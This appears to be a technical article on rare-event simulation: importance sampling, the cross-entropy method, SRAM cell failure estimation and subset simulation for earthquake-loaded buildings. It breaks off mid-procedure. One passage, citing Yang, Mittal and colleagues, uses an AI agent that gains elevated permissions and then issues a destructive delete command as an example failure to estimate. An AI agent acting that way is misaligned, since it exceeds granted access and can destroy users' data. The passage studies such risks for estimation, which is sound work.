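# Rare-event simulation and adaptive importance sampling: finding one-in-a-billion failures

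## Tiny failure probabilities and why plain sampling cannot measure them

Rare-event simulation is the part of applied probability that deals with events so unlikely that an ordinary computer simulation would almost never produce one. An engineer who wants to know how often a building collapses in an earthquake, or how often two aircraft collide, can simulate the system under random disturbances and count the failures. This works if failures are reasonably common. If only one run in a billion fails, the engineer will wait a very long time for the first failure, and much longer for enough failures to estimate how often they occur. Rare-event methods draw the disturbances differently so that failures happen often, then correct the result for the change. The main technique is importance sampling. Adaptive importance sampling also uses the outcomes of early runs to decide where to draw the disturbances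 for later ones.

Rarity is relative to a base distribution, the probability distribution of inputs or events in ordinary operation, such as the strength of earthquakes, the size of a sensor's errors, or how hard the car in front brakes. A failure is rare when this distribution seldom produces the combination of events that leads to it.

The methods grew out of work on radiation shielding. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Kahn (1948) approached the problem by sampling the paths of particles. Few particles get through a thick shield, but so many arrive that even a tiny leaking fraction can be unacceptable, as *Rare event simulation in radiation transport* explains. In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, Andral (2022) dates the first written account of importance sampling to June 1949, when it appeared in papers by Kahn and by Gerald Goertzel under the name "quota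 sampling".

### Where one in a billion matters

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets an explicit target in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for makers of large airliners. The circular classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition should have an average probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

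The figure came from rough estimates. According to the FAA's history, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA does not treat the number as an accident-rate goal or as sufficient proof of safety. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

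Manufacturers arrive at such a number by listing the component faults that would have to coincide and multiplying their probabilities, rather than by counting failures in flight. In one worked example in the circular, a fault with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a two-and-a-half-hour flight coincides with a hidden fault that is present with probability 4 × 10⁻³, giving a combined probability of 10⁻⁹. The pair still fails the rules, because the hidden fault is more likely than one in a thousand. Multiplication works when engineers can list the dangerous combinations and the faults are independent, but the FAA cautions that independence may not hold in practice. When a failure develops through a long interaction between vehicles, software and weather, there may be no short list of combinations. Simulation is then the natural tool, but it has to estimate the same tiny probabilities.

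A tiny failure probability also matters when a system is used very often. A service that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion fails about once a day. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents, language models that run code, manage files and call other programs with little supervision. They argue that because more than a billion users could be running agents at once, developers need to know how often a catastrophic action happens, not just that it is possible.

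### What it costs to count failures

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability p is plain Monte Carlo: draw N independent samples from the base distribution, count the failures, and divide by N. Each run contributes a 1 if it fails and a 0 if it does not. Such a variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of N of them has variance p(1 − p)/N. An error of 10⁻⁶ would be excellent for a probability of one half and useless for a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the sensible yardstick is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the quantity estimated:

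relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Np is the expected number of failures in N runs. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures, and successful runs add almost nothing to it. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures. At p = 10⁻⁹ that means 10¹¹ runs, or a little over three years at a thousand runs a second. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) give a less extreme example in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, in which a relative error of 1% at a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes 10¹⁰ samples.

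Seeing no failures is weak evidence that the failure probability p is tiny. The chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when Np reaches the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. So after N runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N. A million simulated flight hours without a catastrophe are still consistent with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, three thousand times the aviation figure.

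| Failure probability p | Runs for 10% relative error | Runs for 1% relative error | Clean runs needed to put p below this value (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 3 × 10³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Faster computers help only in proportion. Every further factor of ten in rarity costs another factor of ten in runs.

### Importance sampling

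Importance sampling replaces the base distribution, with density f, by a proposal distribution g under which failures are more common. Counting failures under g would of course give the wrong answer, so each failing sample x enters the average with an importance weight, its base probability divided by its proposal probability:

w(x) = f(x)/g(x)

estimate of p = (1/N) × (sum of w(x) over the samples that fail)

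If the proposal makes some failing sequence a million times more likely than it really is, each appearance of that sequence counts for one millionth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, because the proposal probability cancels. A failing x is drawn with probability g(x) and contributes f(x)/g(x), so its average contribution is f(x), and the sum of f(x) over all failures is p. This requires g to give nonzero probability to every failure that is possible under f. If the proposal can never produce one of those failures, that failure drops out of the sum and the estimate converges to a value that is too low.

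Kroese and colleagues estimate the probability that a project of ten activities takes 20 or longer. Some activities can start only when others have finished, and each takes an exponentially distributed random time with mean 1. In a million plain runs, the project took that long three times, giving an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated relative error of 60%. A million runs from a good proposal distribution gave 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated relative error of 2%. The proposal kept the durations exponential but raised their means, to about 4 for an activity on two of the longest chains and to only 1.2 for one that hardly matters. Choosing the proposal by the cross-entropy method took another 500,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 1.45 billion runs for the same 2% error, nearly a thousand times the total of 1.5 million.

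We can check the answer by hand. Five chains of activities can delay the project, and their individual probabilities of reaching 20 add up to about 1.87 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability must be somewhat lower than this sum because two chains can overrun together, and the estimate is also somewhat lower.

Even an estimate this precise can be wrong if the base distribution is wrong. If the true mean durations were 10% longer than assumed, the probability in this example would be about five times as large. The weights would carry that error into the estimate, and no number of runs would reveal it. The FAA says that safety analyses in general are only as accurate as their assumptions, data and techniques.

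In principle, a proposal can be perfect. The perfect proposal is the base distribution conditioned on failure, which discards everything that does not fail and scales up the rest by 1/p, so that g(x) = f(x)/p for every failure. Each weight is then f(x)/g(x) = p, so every draw gives exactly the right answer and the variance is zero. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) remark in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* that a single sample is enough. However, writing down this proposal requires knowing p, which is the quantity being estimated.

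The conditioned distribution is still a useful target. Kroese and colleagues note that Markov chain methods, which move by small random changes from one failing case to another, can sample approximately from it without knowing p. These samples show what failures look like, but they do not by themselves give the probability, because computing their weights would again require p. Kroese and colleagues therefore use the samples to fit an ordinary proposal, then run importance sampling from that.

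### Scarcity and dispersion

With an imperfect proposal, the estimate can go wrong because failures remain infrequent, or because the weights of the failures differ widely. Yang and colleagues write the variance as a sum of exactly these parts. Let r be the fraction of proposal runs that fail, h the base distribution conditioned on failure, and k the proposal conditioned on failure. On a failing run the weight is (p/r) × (h/k). Squaring it, averaging over all runs and subtracting p² gives

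variance of the estimate = (p²/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

where χ² (chi-square divergence) is the average of (h/k − 1)² over failures drawn from the proposal. The term (1 − r)/r is event scarcity, the part of the variance that comes from failures still being infrequent under the proposal. It vanishes when every run fails. The term χ²/r is weight dispersion, the part that comes from importance weights differing widely among the failures, and it vanishes when the proposal keeps the failures in their original proportions. Plain Monte Carlo has r = p and no dispersion at all, and the formula then returns the relative error derived earlier. All of its trouble is scarcity.

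A made-up system that can fail in only two ways shows how much the dispersion term matters. Failure A has base probability 10⁻¹⁰ and failure B has 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p is 10⁻⁹ and B accounts for nine tenths of it. Suppose a search has found A and built a proposal around it that produces A with probability 0.9999 and B with probability 0.0001. Every run fails, so scarcity is zero. But each A has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰, while each B has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is ninety thousand times larger.

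In a batch of a thousand runs, the chance of seeing no B is about 90%. The estimate is then 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the true value, and it looks exact because all thousand weights are identical and the measured spread is zero. Most of the remaining batches contain a single B, which makes the estimate about nine times too high. The average over all batches is correct, but almost no individual batch is close to it. A second proposal, which fails on only half its runs but keeps A and B in their true ratio of one to nine, gives far more accurate estimates.

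| Way of sampling | Fraction of runs that fail | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Relative error with 1,000 runs | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 0 | 100,000% | 10¹¹ |
| Proposal concentrated on A | 1 | 0 | about 8,100 | about 285% | about 810,000 |
| Proposal with A and B in proportion | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | about 3% | 100 |

The lopsided proposal is still an enormous improvement on plain sampling for anyone who runs it 810,000 times. The danger is stopping early, because the first thousand runs give no sign that more are needed. Yang and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty. The failures that contribute most to the dispersion are those the proposal rarely draws, so a finite batch tends to understate the dispersion most where coverage is worst. Analysts monitor the weights they have observed, but steady weights don't guarantee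 that the proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

Long sequences of events make the problem harder. The weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios of base to proposal probability at each step, so small mismatches compound. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of a hundred steps, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

### Scores, and what a search is for

A method that has not yet sampled a failure cannot base its proposal on one. In most of the classical problems, it can instead search using a score, a number computed for each sample that measures how near the sample is to failure. In the project example, the score is the total duration, and failure means a duration of at least 20. A run that takes 12 is not a failure, but it is nearer to one than a run that takes 6, and its long activities suggest which means to increase. A score that also ranks the samples that do not fail is called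 a graded score. It allows a method to set levels, which are intermediate thresholds on the way to the failure threshold. The cross-entropy run on the project passed levels of about 7, 11, 15 and 18 before it reached 20.

A yes-or-no signal gives no such help. Until the first failure appears, every sample has the same value, so the samples don't show where to search next. For an event that unfolds step by step, Yang and colleagues describe an ideal score as the probability that the run will end in failure, given everything so far. This score ranks every partial run correctly, but its value before the first step is p itself, so computing it includes solving the original problem. Training a model to predict failure from recorded runs works little better, because ordinary operation produces only about one failure per 1/p runs.

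In practice people often use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quantity of interest. Yang and colleagues suggest one for an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Scoring the whole chain of events is difficult, but every such failure includes the delete command, so a score for that command alone can guide the search. Some high-scoring runs will be attempts that lacked the permissions, but these only waste computing time, because a separate yes-or-no check decides what counts as a failure. A proxy that gives low values to some real failures is more dangerous, because the search moves away from them and misses them, like failure B in the two-failure example. Directed search, which uses the scores of earlier samples to choose later ones, moves towards high values of whatever score it is given. How efficiently it reaches them is therefore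 a separate question from whether they still mean what the designer wanted.

Searches can have different goals, and the least demanding is to find a single failure. One verified run is enough, and the base distribution matters only for confirming that the run is possible. Testers looking for bugs may want no more than this. In the two-failure system, finding A meets this goal, but repairing A alone would lower the failure probability only from 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

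The most likely failure is the failing sequence of events with the highest probability or density under the base distribution, here B. Designers can use it to decide what to fix first. However, it may account for little of the total failure probability. If a system has a million different failing sequences of similar probability, the most likely one contributes only about a millionth of the total.

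Estimating the probability of failure requires summing the probabilities of all possible failures, including those that no run has produced. Yang and colleagues distinguish their work from red teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, because finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. A regulator with a threshold of 10⁻⁹, or a company deciding whether a remaining risk is tolerable, needs to know this frequency. A proposal distribution can produce thousands of failures and still give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

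## The cross-entropy method on a five-link network and a one-in-a-billion tail

Writing down the perfect proposal requires knowing the failure probability p, so the cross-entropy method searches a family of easily sampled distributions for the one closest to that proposal. Distributions in a family have the same form and differ only in a few adjustable numbers, such as the ten mean durations in the project example. Reuven Rubinstein of the Technion in Haifa introduced the method in 1999. According to Kroese and colleagues, it extended his earlier work on choosing the distribution in the family that gives the smallest variance.

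The base distribution f(x; u) and each candidate proposal f(x; v) belong to the same family, so choosing a proposal means choosing the parameters v.

### The closest member of a family

The method measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two densities g and h it is

D(g, h) = average of ln(g(x)/h(x)) over samples x drawn from g

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if h assigns zero probability to an outcome that g can produce. The order of the two distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If g is a fair coin and h is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, D(g, h) is about 0.51 and D(h, g) is about 0.37.

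The cross-entropy method puts the perfect proposal g* first and the candidate second, so a candidate that rules out a possible failure counts as infinitely far away. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, which gives

D(g*, f(·; v)) = (average of ln g*(x)) − (average of ln f(x; v)), both over failures drawn from g*

The first average does not involve v, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second. The best candidate is therefore the one that gives failures the highest log density on average under g*. We can find it without knowing the unknown probability p. Since g*(x) = f(x; u)/p for every failure, p only multiplies the second average by a constant, 1/p, which doesn't change which v is best.

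To find v in practice, draw a batch from any member f(x; w) of the family and give each failing sample the importance weight W = f(x; u)/f(x; w). The best v then maximises

sum of W × ln f(x; v) over the failing samples

If variable j is exponential with mean v_j, it contributes −ln v_j − x_j/v_j to the log density. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the update formula:

new v_j = (sum of W × x_j over the failing samples) / (sum of W over the failing samples)

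So the new mean of each variable is its weighted average over the failing samples. The same formula gives the means of normal variables with a fixed spread and the probabilities of yes-or-no variables. If all the weights were equal, the update would be an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to those samples.

De Boer and colleagues point out that one could also choose v by minimising the variance of the estimate, but this usually takes a complicated numerical optimisation, whereas the update formula takes one pass through the samples. The two criteria can lead to different choices of v because the variance depends on the average of g*(x)/f(x; v) over failures, while the divergence depends only on the average of the logarithm of this ratio. A few enormous weights therefore raise the divergence much less than the variance.

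### Levels

The update formula averages over the failures in a batch. If p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, a batch of 1,000 runs from the base distribution has about a 1.3% chance of containing any. If it contains none, both sums in the formula are zero and the update is undefined.

The remedy is to raise the level in steps, starting with one that a reasonable fraction of the samples reach. The full procedure is as follows.

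1. Draw a batch of samples from the current proposal, which at the start is the base distribution.
2. Compute the score of each sample and set the level at the value that the top tenth reach. If this is beyond the failure threshold, use the failure threshold itself.
3. Apply the update formula to the samples at or above the level.
4. If the level is still short of the failure threshold, return to step 1 with the new proposal.
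5. Otherwise draw a fresh and usually larger batch from the last proposal, and compute the importance-sampling estimate from it.

The user chooses the share kept in step 2, typically between 1% and 10%. The weights in step 3 always compare the current proposal with the base distribution, never with the previous proposal. Each update therefore fits the proposal to the base distribution conditioned on reaching the current level. Once the level equals the failure threshold, this target is the perfect proposal.

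De Boer and colleagues cite a proof by Tito Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein that, under mild conditions, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds and yields a consistent estimate of the best parameters. The proof concerns large batches, so it doesn't establish whether 1,000 samples per round are enough or whether even the best member of the family works well.

### The five-link network

De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a small network between two points, A and B. Links 1 and 2 leave A, links 4 and 5 lead to B, and link 3 joins the two halfway points, so there are four routes. Each link has a random, exponentially distributed length. The score is the length of the shortest route, and a failure is a score of 2 or more.

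They used 1,000 samples per round and kept the top tenth. Five rounds produced these levels and mean lengths:

| Round | Level | Link 1 (from A) | Link 2 (from A) | Link 3 (cross) | Link 4 (to B) | Link 5 (to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
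| 4 | 1.92 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

In the first round, all samples came from the base distribution, so every weight was 1. The top hundred networks had shortest routes of about 0.58 or more, and the average link lengths among them became the means for the second round. In that round, the top hundred had shortest routes of 1.03 or more. By the fifth round, more than a tenth of the samples exceeded the true threshold of 2, so the procedure used that threshold and stopped.

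The final means show how such a network fails. The means of links 1 and 2 grew most, because every route uses one of them and they are more likely to both be long than the two links into B. The chance that both exceed 2 is e^(−2/0.25 − 2/0.4) = e^(−13), or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the links into B. Most failures combine a long link out of A with a moderately long one into B, so the means of links 4 and 5 rose as well. The cross link has little effect. The dip in link 4's mean from 0.71 to 0.64 and back is sampling noise, since each update uses only about a hundred samples with unequal weights.

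A final batch of 100,000 samples gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 0.03. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples to reach the same relative error, and gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵. On the Pentium III computer that De Boer and colleagues used, the plain run took about 6,350 seconds, the final importance-sampling batch took 3 seconds, and the five rounds before it took less than half a second in total. They put the saving in computing time at roughly 2,000-fold. The saving in samples is about 950-fold. They also list a relative error of 0.165 for a plain run of 10 million samples, which is probably a mistake, because the formula 1/√(Np) gives about 0.09.

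The network is small enough to check by exact integration, which gives p = 1.342 × 10⁻⁵ and shows that about 17% of samples from the final proposal fail. In the variance formula from earlier, event scarcity contributes about 4.7 and weight dispersion about 82. Together they give √(86.5/100,000) ≈ 0.029, which agrees with the reported figure, so nearly all the error comes from weight dispersion. The proposal stretches every link independently, but in a real failure the lengths depend on one another. If link 1 is long, for example, link 4 can be short. No choice of five separate means can reproduce that dependence, so better fitting within this family would not remove the dispersion.

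### A standard normal variable above 6

A standard normal variable exceeds 6 with probability 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost exactly one in a billion. Because the answer is available in advance, we can follow every step of the method by hand. Let the family consist of normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean v, and let the score be the variable x itself. A sample x drawn with mean v has the weight

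W = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − v)²/2) = exp(v²/2 − vx)

Suppose first that the batches are so large that sampling noise vanishes. A normal variable lands more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean one time in ten, so each level L is the current mean plus 1.28. The update then gives the average of the base variable over the cases where it exceeds L. For a standard normal variable this average is φ(L)/Q(L), where φ is the density and Q(L) the probability of exceeding L. In the first round L is 1.28, the density there is 0.1755 and Q is 0.1, so the new mean is 1.755. The next level is 1.755 + 1.282 = 3.04, and so on:

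| Round | Mean sampled from | Level L | Base probability of exceeding L | New mean φ(L)/Q(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.16 |

In the fourth round, the top tenth of samples would begin at 6.08, above the threshold of 6, so the level is 6. About 115 of 1,000 samples exceed it.

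The relative error of the final estimate follows from the average of W² over the final batch, with samples that do not fail counted as zero. For a proposal with mean μ, multiplying W² by the proposal density gives exp(μ²) times a normal density centred on −μ. Hence

average of W² = exp(μ²) × Q(6 + μ)

At μ = 6.16 this is 7.66 × 10⁻¹⁸. Dividing by p², which is 9.73 × 10⁻¹⁹, gives 7.87, and subtracting 1 leaves a squared relative error of 6.87 for a single sample. For a final batch of 1,000,

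relative error = √(6.87/1,000) ≈ 0.083

Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 × 10¹¹ samples to reach the same squared relative error, found by solving 1/(Np) = 0.00687 for N. The cross-entropy method uses 5,000 samples, in four rounds of 1,000 and a final 1,000, which is about 30 million times fewer.

The noise in real batches of 1,000 hardly matters here, because the last mean would vary by roughly 0.02 between repetitions and the relative error is almost flat around its minimum. Minimising the variance directly would give a mean of 6.08 and lower the relative error only from 8.29% to 8.27%. The remaining error again comes mostly from dispersion. About 56% of the final samples fail, so scarcity contributes only 0.8, while dispersion contributes 6.1. A sample just above 6 has a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for a sample at 7, so the estimate depends almost entirely on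 failures just above the threshold.

The computation needed grows very slowly as the event becomes rarer. Raising the threshold from 6 to 12 lowers the probability to 1.8 × 10⁻³³, yet the method would need only nine rounds, and the estimate from a final batch of 1,000 samples would still have a relative error of about 12%. This efficiency depends on a score that rises steadily towards failure and a family of sampling distributions that fits the tail well.

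Updating the standard deviation as well as the mean can make the proposal worse, even though it allows a closer fit. The closest normal distribution to the tail above 6 then has a mean of 6.16 and a standard deviation of only 0.155. Most batches of 1,000 samples from this proposal would give an estimate within a few per cent of the right answer. However, its density falls off much faster than the base density, so the weights grow without limit far out in the tail and the variance of the estimate is infinite, even though the divergence is finite. About one batch in 3,500 contains a sample beyond 6.93, and a single such sample more than doubles the estimate.

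### Many variables at once

Fitting eighty numbers from a hundred samples is harder than fitting one mean. Kroese and colleagues tested this on 80 independent yes-or-no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.1. They wanted the probability that at least 48 come out "yes", which is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. Since all the variables are alike, the best proposal gives each the same probability of "yes", about 0.6.

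The method ran for five rounds of 10,000 samples, keeping the top 1% each time. The fitted probabilities scattered widely around the best value, and a final batch of 50,000 samples gave an estimate of 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 0.3. The true value was 2.7 times higher, more than five estimated standard errors away. Small errors in the fitted probabilities compound in the weights, as they do in long sequences of events, and the measured weights understated the resulting spread.

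The Markov chain approach, which draws the samples for the fit approximately from the perfect proposal, worked better. With 10,000 draws for the fit, a fifth as many, it gave 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a relative error of 0.01. Kroese and colleagues add that the version with levels also improves considerably with 100,000 samples per round instead of 10,000. In similar experiments, the estimates from the version with levels became less reliable as the number of variables grew, while the Markov chain version was essentially unaffected.

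### Dropping the weights turns the estimator into an optimizer

With small changes, the same procedure searches for the highest possible score. The update omits the importance weight, the levels rise until they can go no higher, and there is no final estimation step. Each round fits the family to the best samples of the previous round.

De Boer and colleagues illustrate it with a hidden string of ten binary digits. The score of a guess is the number of digits it gets right. The search starts with a probability of one half for each digit and makes 50 guesses per round. It then sets each probability to the share of ones at that position among the best guesses. The cutoff score for the best guesses was 7, then 9, then 10, and after three rounds all ten probabilities had settled at 0 or 1, matching the hidden string. The search took 150 guesses, and there are 1,024 possible strings. The weights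 were unnecessary because the starting probabilities were arbitrary and the goal was not to estimate how often random guessing succeeds.

For a rare failure, the base distribution is not arbitrary, and the weights tie the search to it. Take again the system with two failures, where B is nine times as likely as A, and suppose the current proposal draws both equally often. Each B then has nine times the weight of an A, so the weighted update restores the true ratio. An unweighted update leaves the shares equal. If A also has a slightly higher score, the optimizer's rising levels will eventually exclude B. The estimator avoids this because its levels stop at the failure threshold, which both failures reach. Kroese writes in *Cross-Entropy Method* that when two solutions are equally good, the optimizer typically fluctuates between them before narrowing down to one.

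For the normal variable, if the update adjusts only the mean, each unweighted round adds 1.755 to it, so the mean reaches 7.02 after four rounds. Most samples are now failures, but they center beyond the most likely failures, which lie just above 6. The base density around 7 is several hundred times lower than at 6.

If the update also adjusts the standard deviation, the search can stall before the mean reaches 6. Each round multiplies the standard deviation by 0.41, so the steps shrink and the mean approaches only 2.98. De Boer and colleagues often smooth the updates, moving only part of the way to each new fit, mainly to keep probabilities from getting stuck at 0 or 1. Smoothing the mean and the standard deviation by the same constant would not help here, because the mean would still approach 2.98, but more slowly.

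An unweighted search can still be used to prepare for an estimate, but the final batch must be weighted relative to the base distribution. If the unweighted updates on the normal variable stop at the threshold of 6, they give a mean of 6.58, and a weighted final batch of 1,000 would have a relative error of about 9%. How much the estimate suffers from omitting weights during the search depends on whether the search has stayed near the failures that carry most of the probability.

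### Memory cells

Chip designers use this combination of search and weighted estimation on static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into processors. Each bit is stored in a cell, usually made of six transistors. Manufacturing leaves every transistor slightly different from its design, and some combinations of these differences make the cell fail. In *Importance sampling for high speed statistical Monte-Carlo simulations*, ter Maten, Doorn and colleagues (2009) start from the goal of losing no more than 0.1% of 10-megabit memories. Because each memory has ten million cells, the failure probability of each cell must be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

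Qazi, Tikekar and colleagues (2010), in *Loop Flattening & Spherical Sampling*, studied how a cell is read. The cell puts a small voltage difference on a pair of wires, and after a fixed delay an amplifier converts that difference into a bit. If the delay is too short, the amplifier's imbalance can outweigh the signal. The base distribution consists of twelve independent normal variables, one for each transistor's threshold voltage. Each sample requires a detailed circuit simulation that returns only pass or fail.

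Without a graded score, the search relies on the base distribution for direction. Failures become common far enough from the nominal design, and the distance from it, in standard deviations, can be computed without simulation. Qazi and colleagues first place 500 points on a sphere around the nominal design and adjust its radius until some of the points, but no more than half, fail. The average direction of these failures gives a starting point. They then try 500 small random moves, accepting only those that end closer to the nominal design at a point where the circuit still fails, so the search moves toward the most likely failure. Finally, they shift the means of the twelve variables to the point they reach and run importance sampling until the relative error is 0.1.

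| Delay before reading | Estimated failure probability | Circuit simulations, search included | Plain runs for similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 picoseconds | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,534 | about 10⁶ |
| 50 picoseconds | 9.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,660 | 1.1 × 10⁷ (projected) |
| 65 picoseconds | 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,214 | 7.5 × 10⁸ (projected) |
| 80 picoseconds | 1.91 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,423 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ (projected) |

A million plain Monte Carlo runs took a week on one workstation. At that speed, the 2,423 simulations behind the estimate in the last row would take about 25 minutes, while plain Monte Carlo would need about a thousand years for the same estimate.

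Plain simulation could confirm only the first row. For the others, Qazi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simple linear function at the same failure levels and extended the final stage to three times its required length to see whether the estimate changed. The normal tail offers another check. The most likely failure they found at 80 picoseconds lies 5.90 standard deviations from the nominal design. If the boundary between passing and failing were a flat surface at that distance, the failure probability would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, the probability that a single standard normal variable exceeds 5.90. The estimate of 1.91 × 10⁻⁹ is very close, so this circuit behaves much like the one-variable example. *Breaking the Simulation Barrier* (Dolecek, Qazi and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study by members of the same group, agreed more closely with plain simulation. It estimated the probability that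 a cell loses its data at low voltage as 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ in under two hours, while forty million plain runs over two months gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

A single shift suits a circuit with one dominant way of failing, but it can miss other ways. It moves the means to the most likely failure, whereas the cross-entropy method would move them to the average failure. Shahid (2012), in *Cross entropy minimization for efficient estimation of SRAM failure rate*, applied cross-entropy fitting to a commercial memory cell and reported that it took 17 to 50 times less computation than earlier fast methods at the same accuracy.

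Recent work has moved from single cells to larger memory circuits with hundreds of variables. *HOLMES* (2026) presents a method for circuits with up to 1,152 variables and compares it with eight other forms of importance sampling, some of which needed more simulations when their weights degenerated. With 576 variables, the new method was 19 times faster than plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo needed only about 100,000 simulations, so the failures in that comparison were far more common than one in a billion.

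## Subset simulation and buildings in earthquakes

The cross-entropy method and the searches on memory cells both need an explicit formula for the proposal distribution, usually one defined by a set of shifted means. Such a formula is hard to write down when a failure depends on a thousand or more random numbers and can happen in many ways, as when an earthquake shakes a building. Subset simulation needs no such formula. It moves a population of samples towards failure in stages and multiplies the fractions that pass each stage to estimate the probability of failure.

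Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the method in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tried it on two structures. The first was a linear oscillator, the simplest model of a swaying building, driven by white noise, a random force whose values at different moments are independent. The second was a five-story building under uncertain earthquake motion. Its floors shift sideways relative to each other, and its frame is hysteretic, so its resistance depends on how the shaking has already deformed it, as with steel that has yielded. For both structures, they estimated the probability of a first excursion, when the response passes a set limit at any moment during the shaking.

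### A ground motion as 1,500 random numbers

A simulated ground motion can start as a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each time step. A 30-second record with 50 steps per second takes 1,500 of them, and their joint distribution is the base distribution. An earthquake model turns the list into ground accelerations, and a structural model computes how the building moves. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, note that engineers commonly convert other kinds of random variables to independent standard normal ones. A natural graded score is the drift, the largest sideways displacement between neighboring floors at any time in the record.

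For a linear oscillator we can work out roughly how the probability falls as the limit rises. Suppose it sways about once a second for 30 seconds, in steady random motion with a standard deviation of 1 cm. It then has about sixty chances to pass a limit of b cm, thirty in each direction. A standard approximation, which treats these chances as independent, gives

p ≈ 1 − exp(−60 × e^(−b²/2))

The failure probability falls from about 10⁻³ at 4.7 cm to 10⁻⁶ at 6.0 cm and 10⁻⁹ at 7.05 cm.

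The sixty chances also explain why a single shifted proposal does badly here. Each moment and direction has its own most likely ground motion, which builds up the sway so that it peaks at that moment. A proposal centered on a peak at 12 seconds would seldom produce a failure at 20 seconds, and any such failure would have an enormous weight. Papaioannou and colleagues report that the variance of importance sampling with a single center increases dramatically when there are many variables. A proposal with many centers can work, but they add that the best one is hard to find for nonlinear structures in high dimensions.

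### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Let F₁ be the event that the drift reaches a first level, F₂ the event that it reaches a higher one, and so on up to F_M, which is failure itself. A ground motion that reaches a high level has also reached every lower one, so

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_M given F_M−1)

If each factor is one tenth, nine factors make 10⁻⁹. A thousand samples are enough to estimate each of them fairly well.

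The idea is much older than its use in earthquake engineering. *Subset sampling method*, in the documentation for the uncertainty-analysis software library OpenTURNS, traces it to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work in particle physics, where they called it splitting. Mathematicians later developed it as multilevel splitting, and engineers mostly know it as subset simulation, Au and Beck's name for it.

The difficulty lies in sampling from the conditional distributions. To estimate the ninth factor we need ground motions that already reach the eighth level, and only one in a hundred million does. Drawing from the base distribution and throwing away the rest would bring back the whole cost of plain Monte Carlo. Subset simulation instead builds new samples from the survivors of the previous level. With 1,000 samples per level it runs as follows:

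1. Draw 1,000 ground motions from the base distribution and simulate the building under each.
2. Set the first level at the drift that the top hundred reach.
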